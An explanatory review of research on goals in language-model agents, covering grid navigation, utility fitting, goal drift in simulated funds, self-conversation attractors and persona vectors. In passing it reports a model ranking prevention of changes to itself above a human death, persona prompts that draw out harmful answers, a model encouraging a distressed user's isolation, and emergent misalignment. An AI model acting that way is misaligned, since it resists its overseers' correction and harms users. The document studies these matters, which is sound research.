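An experimenter can give a language model a goal in words, then add other things it might pursue to the same task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

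The first experiments gave the agent a single goal, on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells that ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route. On average, 97.3% of moves were correct on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was correct on open floors, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The low score in mazes therefore reflects the difficulty of the task rather than a weak goal.

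### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch the key first. In another, there was a key but no door. In a third, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. They compared this third kind of grid with an identical one that had no key.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Correct moves | Runs that picked up the key |
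|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The success rate is almost the same in the first two rows. With the door in place, the model reached both the key and the goal in every run, so a one-goal measure would give either target a perfect score. With the door removed, the model left the key alone in 83% of runs and still reached the goal, which shows that the key was a means to the goal. Van Dijk's relevant goal information would not detect this subgoal, just as it did not detect the messenger's key on its hook.

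The key still influenced the model's moves somewhat when it was useless. Of the moves that left the shortest route, 75% took the model closer to the key. Such moves made up less than 3% of the total, so they barely affected the success rate. A random mistake on a grid brings the agent closer to the key about half the time, so chance would explain some of the moves toward it.

In the grids with two paths, the key slightly raised the share of correct moves and slightly lowered the success rate, so whether it appeared to help depends on which of these two reasonable scores is used. With about 100 pairs of runs, chance could easily produce either difference. The preference for the path with the key is clearer, provided the model would otherwise have split its runs evenly. Checking this requires knowing how often the model took the same path when the key was absent. Arghal and colleagues instead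 report that runs with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Even two runs on an identical grid would differ somewhat, because the model chooses its moves partly at random.

They suspect that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. That could be a second goal or a habit. The model may also fetch the key as a precaution, which would be sensible if it hasn't checked for a door, since the prompt explains what keys and doors do. An experimenter could test this by stating in the prompt that the grid has no door. The model should then stop fetching the key if it was only taking a precaution, but not if it has a liking for keys.

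### Wrong moves on the right map

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief about the maze as well as from a competing goal. Arghal and colleagues investigated the model's beliefs by training probes on its activations. Each probe took the activations and a cell's coordinates and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% at best, while a linear probe classified only 39.1% correctly. The recovered map usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but it also marked neighbouring squares and missed many walls.

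They then asked whether each move was correct on the recovered map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the map, so many failures may be sensible steps by an agent with an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. The share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. A success rate counts both these moves and a detour to the key as failures, without distinguishing between them.

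Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were correct on the recovered map, compared with about 87% in the real maze. This counts against this reading, because if the model steered by the recovered map, the map should predict its moves better than the real maze does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reducing each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the map predicted the moves better than the real maze did. But if a move counts as correct whenever it suits any candidate, adding candidates can only raise the score, much as a richer class of utility functions can only raise MEG.

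The model writes out some reasoning before each move. The probes' accuracy on the map fell from about 75% before this reasoning to 60% after it. A separate decoder predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, where guessing would give 25%. For the next five moves together, it did better with activations from before the reasoning, at 7.3% against a chance rate of 0.1%. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole journey with a sharper decision about the next step, a change that a score for the final outcome would not measure.

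Arghal and colleagues found it easier to read the model's activations than to change its moves by editing them. They made 456 attempts in which they replaced the activations in one layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, and the model's chosen move never changed. It always changed when they replaced the activations in all the layers at once. By contrast, changing a single number in the maze-solving network's activations often changed its behavior. These probes also covered only the grids with one goal, so there is no evidence yet about how the model represents a useless key.

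### The rat and the three cheeses

If the key is a second goal, the model's route has to combine two goals, and the result depends on what one combines. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) shows this with a rat and three cheeses. Goal A is to reach a big cheese and collect a small blue one on the way. Goal B is the same, except that the small cheese is pink.

Suppose the big cheese is 240 cm straight ahead, and the small ones are level with the halfway point, one 50 cm to the left and the other 50 cm to the right. (These distances are invented.) The rat's best route for goal A goes by way of the blue cheese, in two legs of 130 cm, and its best route for goal B is the mirror image. Now suppose the rat wants to collect both small cheeses before it reaches the big one.

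| Route | Length | Cheeses |
|---|---|---|
| Best for goal A | 260 cm | Big and blue |
| Best for goal B | 260 cm | Big and pink |
| Average of the two routes | 240 cm | Big only |
| Best for A or B, decided by a coin | 260 cm | Big and one small |
| Best for the combined goal | 360 cm | All three |

The average route runs straight up the middle and misses both small cheeses, so it achieves neither A nor B. The best route for the combined goal includes the 100 cm from the blue cheese to the pink one, and neither original route contains that crossing.

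An observer could study the rat on days when it has goal A and on days when it has goal B, describe both correctly, and still get the third day wrong. She might mistake the crossing for evidence of another goal. Finding attractors one at a time has the same weakness, because it shows where the agent goes when each goal acts alone. Adding up the results describes the agent only if the goals also act separately when they are present together. The patrol robot meets this condition because its controller adds the two pulls. The robot can get stuck halfway, but an agent that planned for both places would have no reason to.

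Switching works better than averaging in this example. If the rat follows its policy for A until it has the blue cheese and then follows its policy for B, it crosses to the pink cheese and goes on to the big one, which is the best route. But the rule for when to switch isn't part of either goal, and the observer has to find it separately.

### Adding rewards instead of routes

We can also combine the goals first and then work out the behaviour, as Ashwood's method does with the goal maps of the labyrinth mice. Adding rewards avoids the straight line up the middle, but it replaces the requirement to meet both goals with a trade-off between them. The first small cheese adds 20 cm to the rat's journey and the second adds another 100 cm. If a small cheese is worth 50 cm of running, the rat that maximises the sum collects exactly one. Such a compromise suits the household with its heating bill,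 but not the partygoer, who needs both a glass and some ginger ale.

Some goals don't fit any sum of this kind. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem by Abel and others showing that, for some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no reward that depends only on the current situation ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. In an invented example, a courier delivers the left shoe of a pair to one of two houses, and then delivers the right shoe. Either house is acceptable, as long as both shoes go to the same one.

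Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for leaving the left shoe at the first and second house, and b₁ and b₂ those for the right shoe. The acceptable deliveries earn a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂, and the unacceptable ones earn a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. Each pair adds up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable deliveries can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The enlarged-state repair removes this problem by letting the reward also depend on where the first shoe went.

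Subgoals can also conflict with the goal they are meant to serve. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who sets a subgoal of beating her time from the day before. If she rewards herself for every improvement but has no penalty for getting slower, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. The subgoal preserves her original goal only if she also penalizes herself for getting slower.

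### One utility function for a whole model

The opposing view is that one utility function can already summarise how a language model trades things off. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer.

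Each outcome x receives an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model prefers x 84% of the time. The fitting procedure chooses the averages and variances that best match the recorded answers.

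Mazeika and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that these utilities are more than a convenient summary:

- In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce one in 25% of triples.
- Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the chances themselves.
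- The value that larger models gave to an intermediate state increasingly matched where it was likely to lead, as one would expect of a means to an end. With unrealistic probabilities, the match disappeared.
- When the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The utilities also imply exchange rates. GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. We could not infer this kind of weight from a household that keeps its rooms at 18 degrees, but here we can estimate it from a large set of choices.

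Mazeika and colleagues ask every question with the options in both orders and pool the answers, so that order does not influence the result. A model that always picks the first option then counts as indifferent. Pooling is a sensible way to handle order, but pooling across settings would also make a model seem indifferent if it firmly prefers x in one setting and y in another, just as averaging over hunger made the mouse seem indifferent to cheese.

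### When the same question comes with a task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes, either without any context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Earlier checks had shown that the utilities persist when the questions are translated, reworded or preceded by unrelated text, but none had changed the model's task.

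The broad order of the 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. For instance, saving lives stayed above receiving money. The order changed more within narrower groups, such as lives in different regions, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

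The ratio of 2.47 somewhat overstates the effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the setting had no effect. The average shift between two settings was a factor of about 1.55. In a related test of how models rank countries, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for Llama-3.3-70B, against 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the randomness of the answers. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of utilities, one for each context. They leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user would like to read.

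A second criticism is that utilities fitted to a model's choices may not predict how well it works for the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back from the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

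The models could have done better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard. The sponsor's promise also had some effect, since work done for an obviously harmful cause won only 40.5% of its comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The utilities therefore predict choices but don't act as incentives, at least in these tasks. They could still guide a model that has to choose between two actions, as in the small example of the question about the painting.

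Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function reproduced the estimates. This is weaker evidence against Mazeika's view, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences.

A single utility function thus accurately describes a model's preferences between outcomes it ranks far apart, but poorly describes the rates at which the model would exchange things of similar value. Trade-offs depend on these rates, so if an agent has to weigh two goals, researchers would need to measure the exchange rate in the task it is doing.

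### Pressure from a second goal

Hypothetical choices have no consequences and take one step. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) followed agents through long tasks in which two goals conflict. Each agent managed a fund's portfolio in a simulated stock market. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

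Goal drift is an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. Arike and colleagues measured it by comparing the share of the budget invested in the right stocks with and without the pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. Four models from 2024 drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when told simply to maximise profits, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

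A harder version told the agent to earn money first so that it could reduce emissions later. GPT-4o mini often failed to return to the emissions goal after 16 quarters of earning money, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no wrong stocks even after 64 quarters. The agents were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy new ones they should have avoided.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models, mostly from 2025. Under pressure alone, these models hardly drifted over 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Although the instructions and pressure stayed the same, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

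Another experiment used a hospital queue, in which the agent had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths put pressure on it to go by medical need. Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift in this setting, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount. The score is the fraction of pairs of insured and uninsured patients that are in the wrong order, with the uninsured patient ahead. With two of each, the order uninsured, insured, uninsured, insured has three of four pairs wrong, for a score of 0.75. If need is unrelated to insurance, an agent that sorts purely by need scores 0.5 on average, the same as one that shuffles the queue, so the score doesn't distinguish an agent with a humane second goal from one with no goal.

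### A weak goal, a second goal or a new context?

In one test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. Nearly every run then followed one goal or the other almost perfectly. An average drift of 0.5 can therefore mean that half the runs drifted completely and half not at all. If drift came from a weak goal, one would expect partial pursuit of the goal within each run instead.

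Part of the apparent weakness comes from how drift is scored. Suppose an agent takes over a portfolio after 42 quarters of investment in low-emission stocks, puts all its new money into profitable ones for ten quarters, and sells nothing. If the budget is the same every quarter and prices stay level, only 10/52 of the portfolio is in the right stocks, and the drift is 0.81. If the first phase had lasted 26 quarters, the drift would be 0.72. Several models behaved roughly like this, buying the right stocks but keeping the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget. It looks more like a failure to finish the task than a change of goal, and the unsold shares are enough to explain why the score is higher after a longer first phase.

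Unclear instructions explain some of the drift too. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say that existing shares counted as part of the budget, and stopped drifting when the prompt made this clear. Likewise, an agent told only to maximise profits might reasonably take an email from a worried stakeholder as new information about the fund's goals.

Some evidence suggests a second goal. The models in the first study drifted much further from the profit goal toward the emissions goal than the other way. This could reflect a standing preference for the environment, although Arike and colleagues note that the messages in the two conditions may not have been equally persuasive. They also found that appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest worked better than blunt demands. So perhaps the agent had one goal throughout, to help the people it hears from, and the messages changed what helping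 seemed to require. The same ambiguity arises for the mouse that satisfies its current need, where hunger plays the role that the emails play here.

The takeover experiment suggests that the drift comes from context, because only the history differed. *Technical Report* had already suggested that a model continues whatever pattern of behaviour appears in its conversation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's first phase with filler text of the same length, the agent drifted little. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

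Copying past behavior would explain both of Qwen3-235B's failures. It adopted GPT-4o mini's drift, and it kept pursuing profits after its own system prompt had changed the goal to emissions. Under Flint's definition, the second failure counts as robustness, because the agent kept its goal when someone altered its instructions. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the new prompt is a disturbance or a command. Copying explains Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior less well, because it also inherited the drift but switched goals at once when the prompt changed. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the differences between the models either. When a user openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B kept to the prompt more often than most of the models, and Gemini usually followed the user.

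Treating the history as a context makes sense of these results, but every conversation has its own history, so no run could count as drift. An experimenter can limit this problem by giving the portfolio from a drifted run to a new copy of the same model, with the same instructions but no record of earlier decisions. If the new copy sells the shares that conflict with the instructions, the history was sustaining the drift. If it keeps them, the cause lies in the model, the instructions or the difficulty of the task, which the experimenter can then vary one at a time.

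## Language models that change persona

Giving a drifted portfolio to a new copy of a model is a useful control because everything that happened earlier in a conversation reaches the model only as text. The model uses that text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. We can therefore treat a conversation as a dynamical system whose state is the text so far. The prompt sets the initial state, and each message changes it.

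The model passes more than words from one step to the next. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 internal links to earlier positions when it predicts the token that follows the first hundred or so. But the model computes all these links from the text, so we don't need to add them to the state.

The text only grows, like the complete history in Butterfield's goal function, so it never returns to an earlier state. An attractor can therefore exist only in some summary of the text, such as its topic, its tone, or a pattern in the model's internal activity. With some summaries, we learn nothing about the model from finding an attractor. For example, if we record only whether a conversation has passed 1,000 words, every conversation that continues long enough reaches that state and stays there. A summary also omits details that can affect what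 comes next. Two conversations about climbing may continue quite differently if one is a quarrel, just as the patrol robot may leave the midpoint in either direction.

### Paraphrases that alternate

The text can return to an earlier state if the experimenter throws the old text away at each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each round started from the latest version alone, so the rule was

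Tₙ₊₁ = P(Tₙ),

where Tₙ is the text after n rounds and P is the model's paraphrasing.

The experiment used 1,000 English sentences and eight models. Each version of a sentence came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, rather than moving steadily further from the original. For example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection".

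To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They subtracted the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) from 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o mini 0.83. The score alone doesn't show a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would also score 1. Comparing every pair of rounds does provide evidence of a cycle, since texts from even rounds resembled each other, as did texts from odd rounds.

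The cycle survived both random switching between four prompts and alternating between four models. Editing 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when words were replaced with synonyms, to 0.66 when words were inserted or deleted, and to 0.62 when words were swapped. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the edits make the texts differ. Editing the text once and then continuing the rounds without further edits would be a cleaner test of whether it returns to the same two forms.

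When Wang and colleagues required each version to differ from the previous two, the cycle lengthened to three versions. This suggests that the text cycles because an earlier version is already a valid paraphrase, with the same meaning as the current text but different wording. Selecting the most probable of the model's ten candidates each round also contributed, since choosing among them at random weakened the cycle.

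The model followed the prompt in every round, and repeated prompting made it cycle between the two versions, so neither version is a goal in any useful sense. An observer who took the "safeguard" version as the target would find that the model reached it about half the time and then left, as the patrol robot leaves each end of its round.

### Two copies in conversation

A model can also supply both sides of a conversation. The AI company Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to the model's 2025 system card, which describes its tests, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90–100% of the conversations. They then thanked each other effusively, and by 30 turns most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this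 the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, but only 16.5% of conversations contained any. These counts would be more informative alongside counts from another model or from ordinary conversations. For example, "every" ranks second on the list of words and appears in all the transcripts, as it might in any long text.

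How often the model reaches this supposed target depends on the context. In automated audits, where the model had a specific and sometimes harmful task, it reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. When the two copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after thanking each other but without any bliss. When Anthropic showed Claude the long transcripts, Claude wrote that such conversations ought to continue. But copies that were free to continue usually didn't, so the spiritual exchanges may be partly a result of two polite speakers being unable to end the conversation.

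Other models settle into different behavior. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal study with five opening prompts, two copies of GPT-5.2 in conversation kept designing frameworks and procedures. When the instructions forbade this, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision system. When the instructions also set climbing as the topic, the copies kept to it in all three runs, though they discussed it like engineers diagnosing a fault. The conversation therefore returned to its usual pattern when disturbed by the ban alone, but not when the instructions also set a concrete topic.

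The same study tested OLMo, an open model with published snapshots from its training. With a snapshot from partway through training, all five conversations ended up repeating two messages word for word. Conversations with later snapshots had no common endpoint. This suggests that further training can remove an attractor, but five conversations per snapshot is a small sample.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third party's summary of experiments on Anthropic's models, covers 200 conversations for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. The figure for Opus 4 is far below the 90–100% in the system card, perhaps because a conversation can explore consciousness without it being the main topic.

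Bliss also occurs in models from other developers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached spiritual or purely symbolic exchanges in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, and assigned each dialogue to one of six phases. The list of phases was fixed and ended in bliss, so the judge couldn't record a destination that wasn't on it.

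### Does each model have its own destination?

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried to answer this without deciding in advance where the conversations would end up. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against a copy of themselves or another model. A separate program turned each message into 384 numbers, chosen so that similar messages get similar numbers. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average for each topic so that debates on different topics could be compared.

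Debates between copies of the same model began in a region shared across models and moved toward different regions for different models. To measure how separate these regions are, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between one model's end points and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the average squared distance of the first model's end points from their own centre. All eight ratios were above one, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08, which they read as evidence of separate basins.

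However, this score can never fall below one. Suppose that two models each end half their debates at −1 and half at +1 on a single scale. The squared distances between their end points are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, and each model's own spread is 1. The score is therefore 2, even though both models end in the same places. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The controls are better evidence, because the trajectories still separated when both copies were neutral discussants instead of a supporter and an opponent, and repeated runs with three random seeds ended in similar regions.

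When two different models debated, their end points were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved toward its partner's usual end point, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano most, at 0.67. Some of this movement would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's debate with itself ended unusually far from the partner's region, a second run would probably end closer by chance. Repeating the debates between copies of the same model would show how much of the movement to subtract.

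The results also depend on how behavior is summarized, for example by style or by opinion. Two copies of Grok on opposite sides of a debate came to write in similar ways, but their stated opinions remained stable and distinct.

*Mapping LLM attractor states*, a 2026 proposal to chart such regions and test their stability, involves asking a model how it feels after it has read a conversation in an attractor state. A commenter on the post suggested asking the same question after ordinary text as a further control. If the answers still cluster together, the question may have produced the cluster.

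### Directions for traits and roles

Researchers can also look for personas inside the model. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which summarise a character trait as a direction in the model's activations. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes the procedure. For a trait such as flattery, one writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 answers. The persona vector is

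v = ā(Y⁺) − ā(Y⁻),

as *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) writes it, where ā is the average activation, Y⁺ the answers with the trait and Y⁻ the answers without it. Mini and colleagues built the cheese vector for their maze-solving mouse in much the same way.

Some versions filter the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses only those that another model scores at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Researchers can then monitor how far the model's activations lie along the vector, or add a multiple of it to push the model toward the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both uses.

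A trait can have more than one direction, though. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for the same traits from descriptions, dialogues and stories, and the vectors from different kinds of text were more than 60 degrees apart. On the model Apertus-8B, vectors from descriptions changed the trait score by 25.9 points on average when the test also used descriptions, but by 14.5 when it used dialogues. So whether a model appears to have left a persona may depend on which vector an observer uses to measure it.

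Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They chose 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and hive, and had three open models answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They removed the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role. They also computed a vector for the Assistant, the helpful character these models display by default.

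The main difference between the role vectors was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, with the Assistant close by, and bards, ghosts and similar figures were at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to claim a human name and a life story. Pushing Llama and Gemma to the extreme produced mystical, poetic prose, somewhat like the late stages of the Claude conversations. One could check for a connection by measuring where two copies of an open model fall on this axis as they talk.

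The axis describes only part of a persona. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. The whole space of roles, of which the axis is one dimension, accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

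The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, rather than on a tendency to stay near a stable position. Earlier turns could still matter despite the 10% figure, because how far a reply has moved depends on where the previous reply was, and the new message doesn't contain that information. An experimenter could test for memory by sending the same message after very different conversations. The replies would fall at the same position each time if only the latest message mattered, but might stay near different positions if the model had several stable ones.

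In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who arranges insider trading. The model moved away from the Assistant persona and gave unethical advice. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. They take this as a sign of an Assistant attractor. But ordinary questions like these tend to bring out the Assistant, so they may have caused the return. Using messages that suit a broker and an assistant equally well would test whether the model returns without such questions.

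A model can also drift toward its default persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies of models that are given a character or set of rules. One study found that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, and another found that they eventually revert to their default style. A likely cause is that, as the conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text and gets less of the model's attention.

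Long coding sessions can also make a model drift from the Assistant persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found drift across model families. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Lu and colleagues found otherwise for coding, but their conversations had at most 15 turns, while some *ContextEcho* sessions ran to hundreds of steps. Compressing the session history to save space didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder largely restored the intended manner.

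### Holding the model in place

To keep models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. At selected layers they changed the activation h to

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the bracket gives −3 and the formula adds three units of v, which brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes.

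They tested this on prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers. Without intervention, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. That is a large improvement, but a 60% cut would still leave harmful answers between 26% and 35% of the time, far above the models' original rate of at most 4.5% on the same questions without a persona.

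The limit worked well in the case studies. With it in place, a model that had encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people suggested that the user seek support. But the limit holds the model near a particular state, so this result isn't evidence that the state is an attractor that the model would return to by itself.

### A basin or a character?

There are two ways to understand a persona's goals. On the basin reading, each persona is an attractor with its own goals, and the prompt selects the basin. On the character reading, a single process predicts text, and the prompt sets its parameters. The goals belong to the character in the text, as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. Beckmann and Butlin trace the character reading to the "simulators" view of 2022 and 2023, according to which a model can play a wide range of characters. They add that many researchers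 now give more weight to the stable persona that training produces.

The comparison with a ball is imperfect. A ball on a track keeps no record of where it started, but the prompt sets the starting point and normally stays in the text, where it influences every later step. An experimenter could separate these two roles by deleting the prompt after ten turns. The persona should then continue on the basin reading, but weaken on the character reading unless the earlier replies are enough to sustain it.

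Those earlier replies also complicate the test of return after a disturbance. Suppose a model only predicts text, and does so by estimating whether the speaker is a pirate or an accountant. The odds start even, and a line typical of either speaker is three times as likely to come from that speaker as from the other. After five pirate lines, the odds are 243 to 1 in favour of the pirate. Inserting one accountant line lowers them only to 81 to 1, and the model goes on writing as the pirate. If the accountant line is inserted after a single pirate line, the odds become even again.

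A pure predictor can also recover from a disturbance, but an experimenter can identify it because its resistance depends on the evidence in the transcript. To test for this, the experimenter could insert the same line early and late in a conversation, then repeat the late test after rewriting the character's previous replies in a neutral style. If the persona still recovers, something other than the transcript must be sustaining it.

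The default Assistant is the best candidate for such a persona, because training has built it into the model. This is consistent with how assigned characters revert to the default as their instructions lose influence. But the model's tendency to return to it is evidently weak, because an emotional or philosophical conversation is enough to overcome it. A pirate who exists only because of a prompt seems more naturally understood as a character.

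Training can also create other lasting personas, as in emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin describe cases in which researchers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it begins to act like an "evil" character in unrelated contexts. This supports the idea that a persona's traits come as a set. But the character reading can also explain the change, if training has altered the model's default prediction about who is speaking.

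Goals that persist across a model's personas would be evidence about the process underlying those personas. An experimenter could have the model play a pirate, a nurse and the Assistant, give each the same pairs of outcomes to choose between, and fit a utility function to each one's choices. If all three shared a preference that didn't suit their characters, it would be hard to attribute that preference to the characters alone. Trhlik and colleagues found that the broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between writing tasks, but the model may have kept the Assistant persona throughout, whether it was writing a Reddit post or a school essay.

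In Ko and Geiping's debates, some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it as the debate went on, which suggests that a tendency of the model affected how it played its role. That tendency needn't be a goal. The debates covered 20 unrelated topics, so the growing support may just reflect a habit of agreeing.

The information broker example shows that a model can play one persona's role while keeping another's goals. When Lu and colleagues held Qwen near the Assistant, it still played the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a prompt selects one basin with one complete set of goals. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* tracks several persona directions within a single answer, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steers two traits at a time from a list of 53.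 Such methods could show which parts of a persona change together and which an experimenter can change separately.

Until we know what the goals belong to, it is unclear which conversations a measure of goals should combine. Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates for what a mind in a language model might be: the model's activity in one conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which it appears. If the goals belong to a persona across conversations, an observer should pool all of those conversations. If they belong to a persona within one conversation, the observer should score each conversation separately and split it wherever the persona changes.
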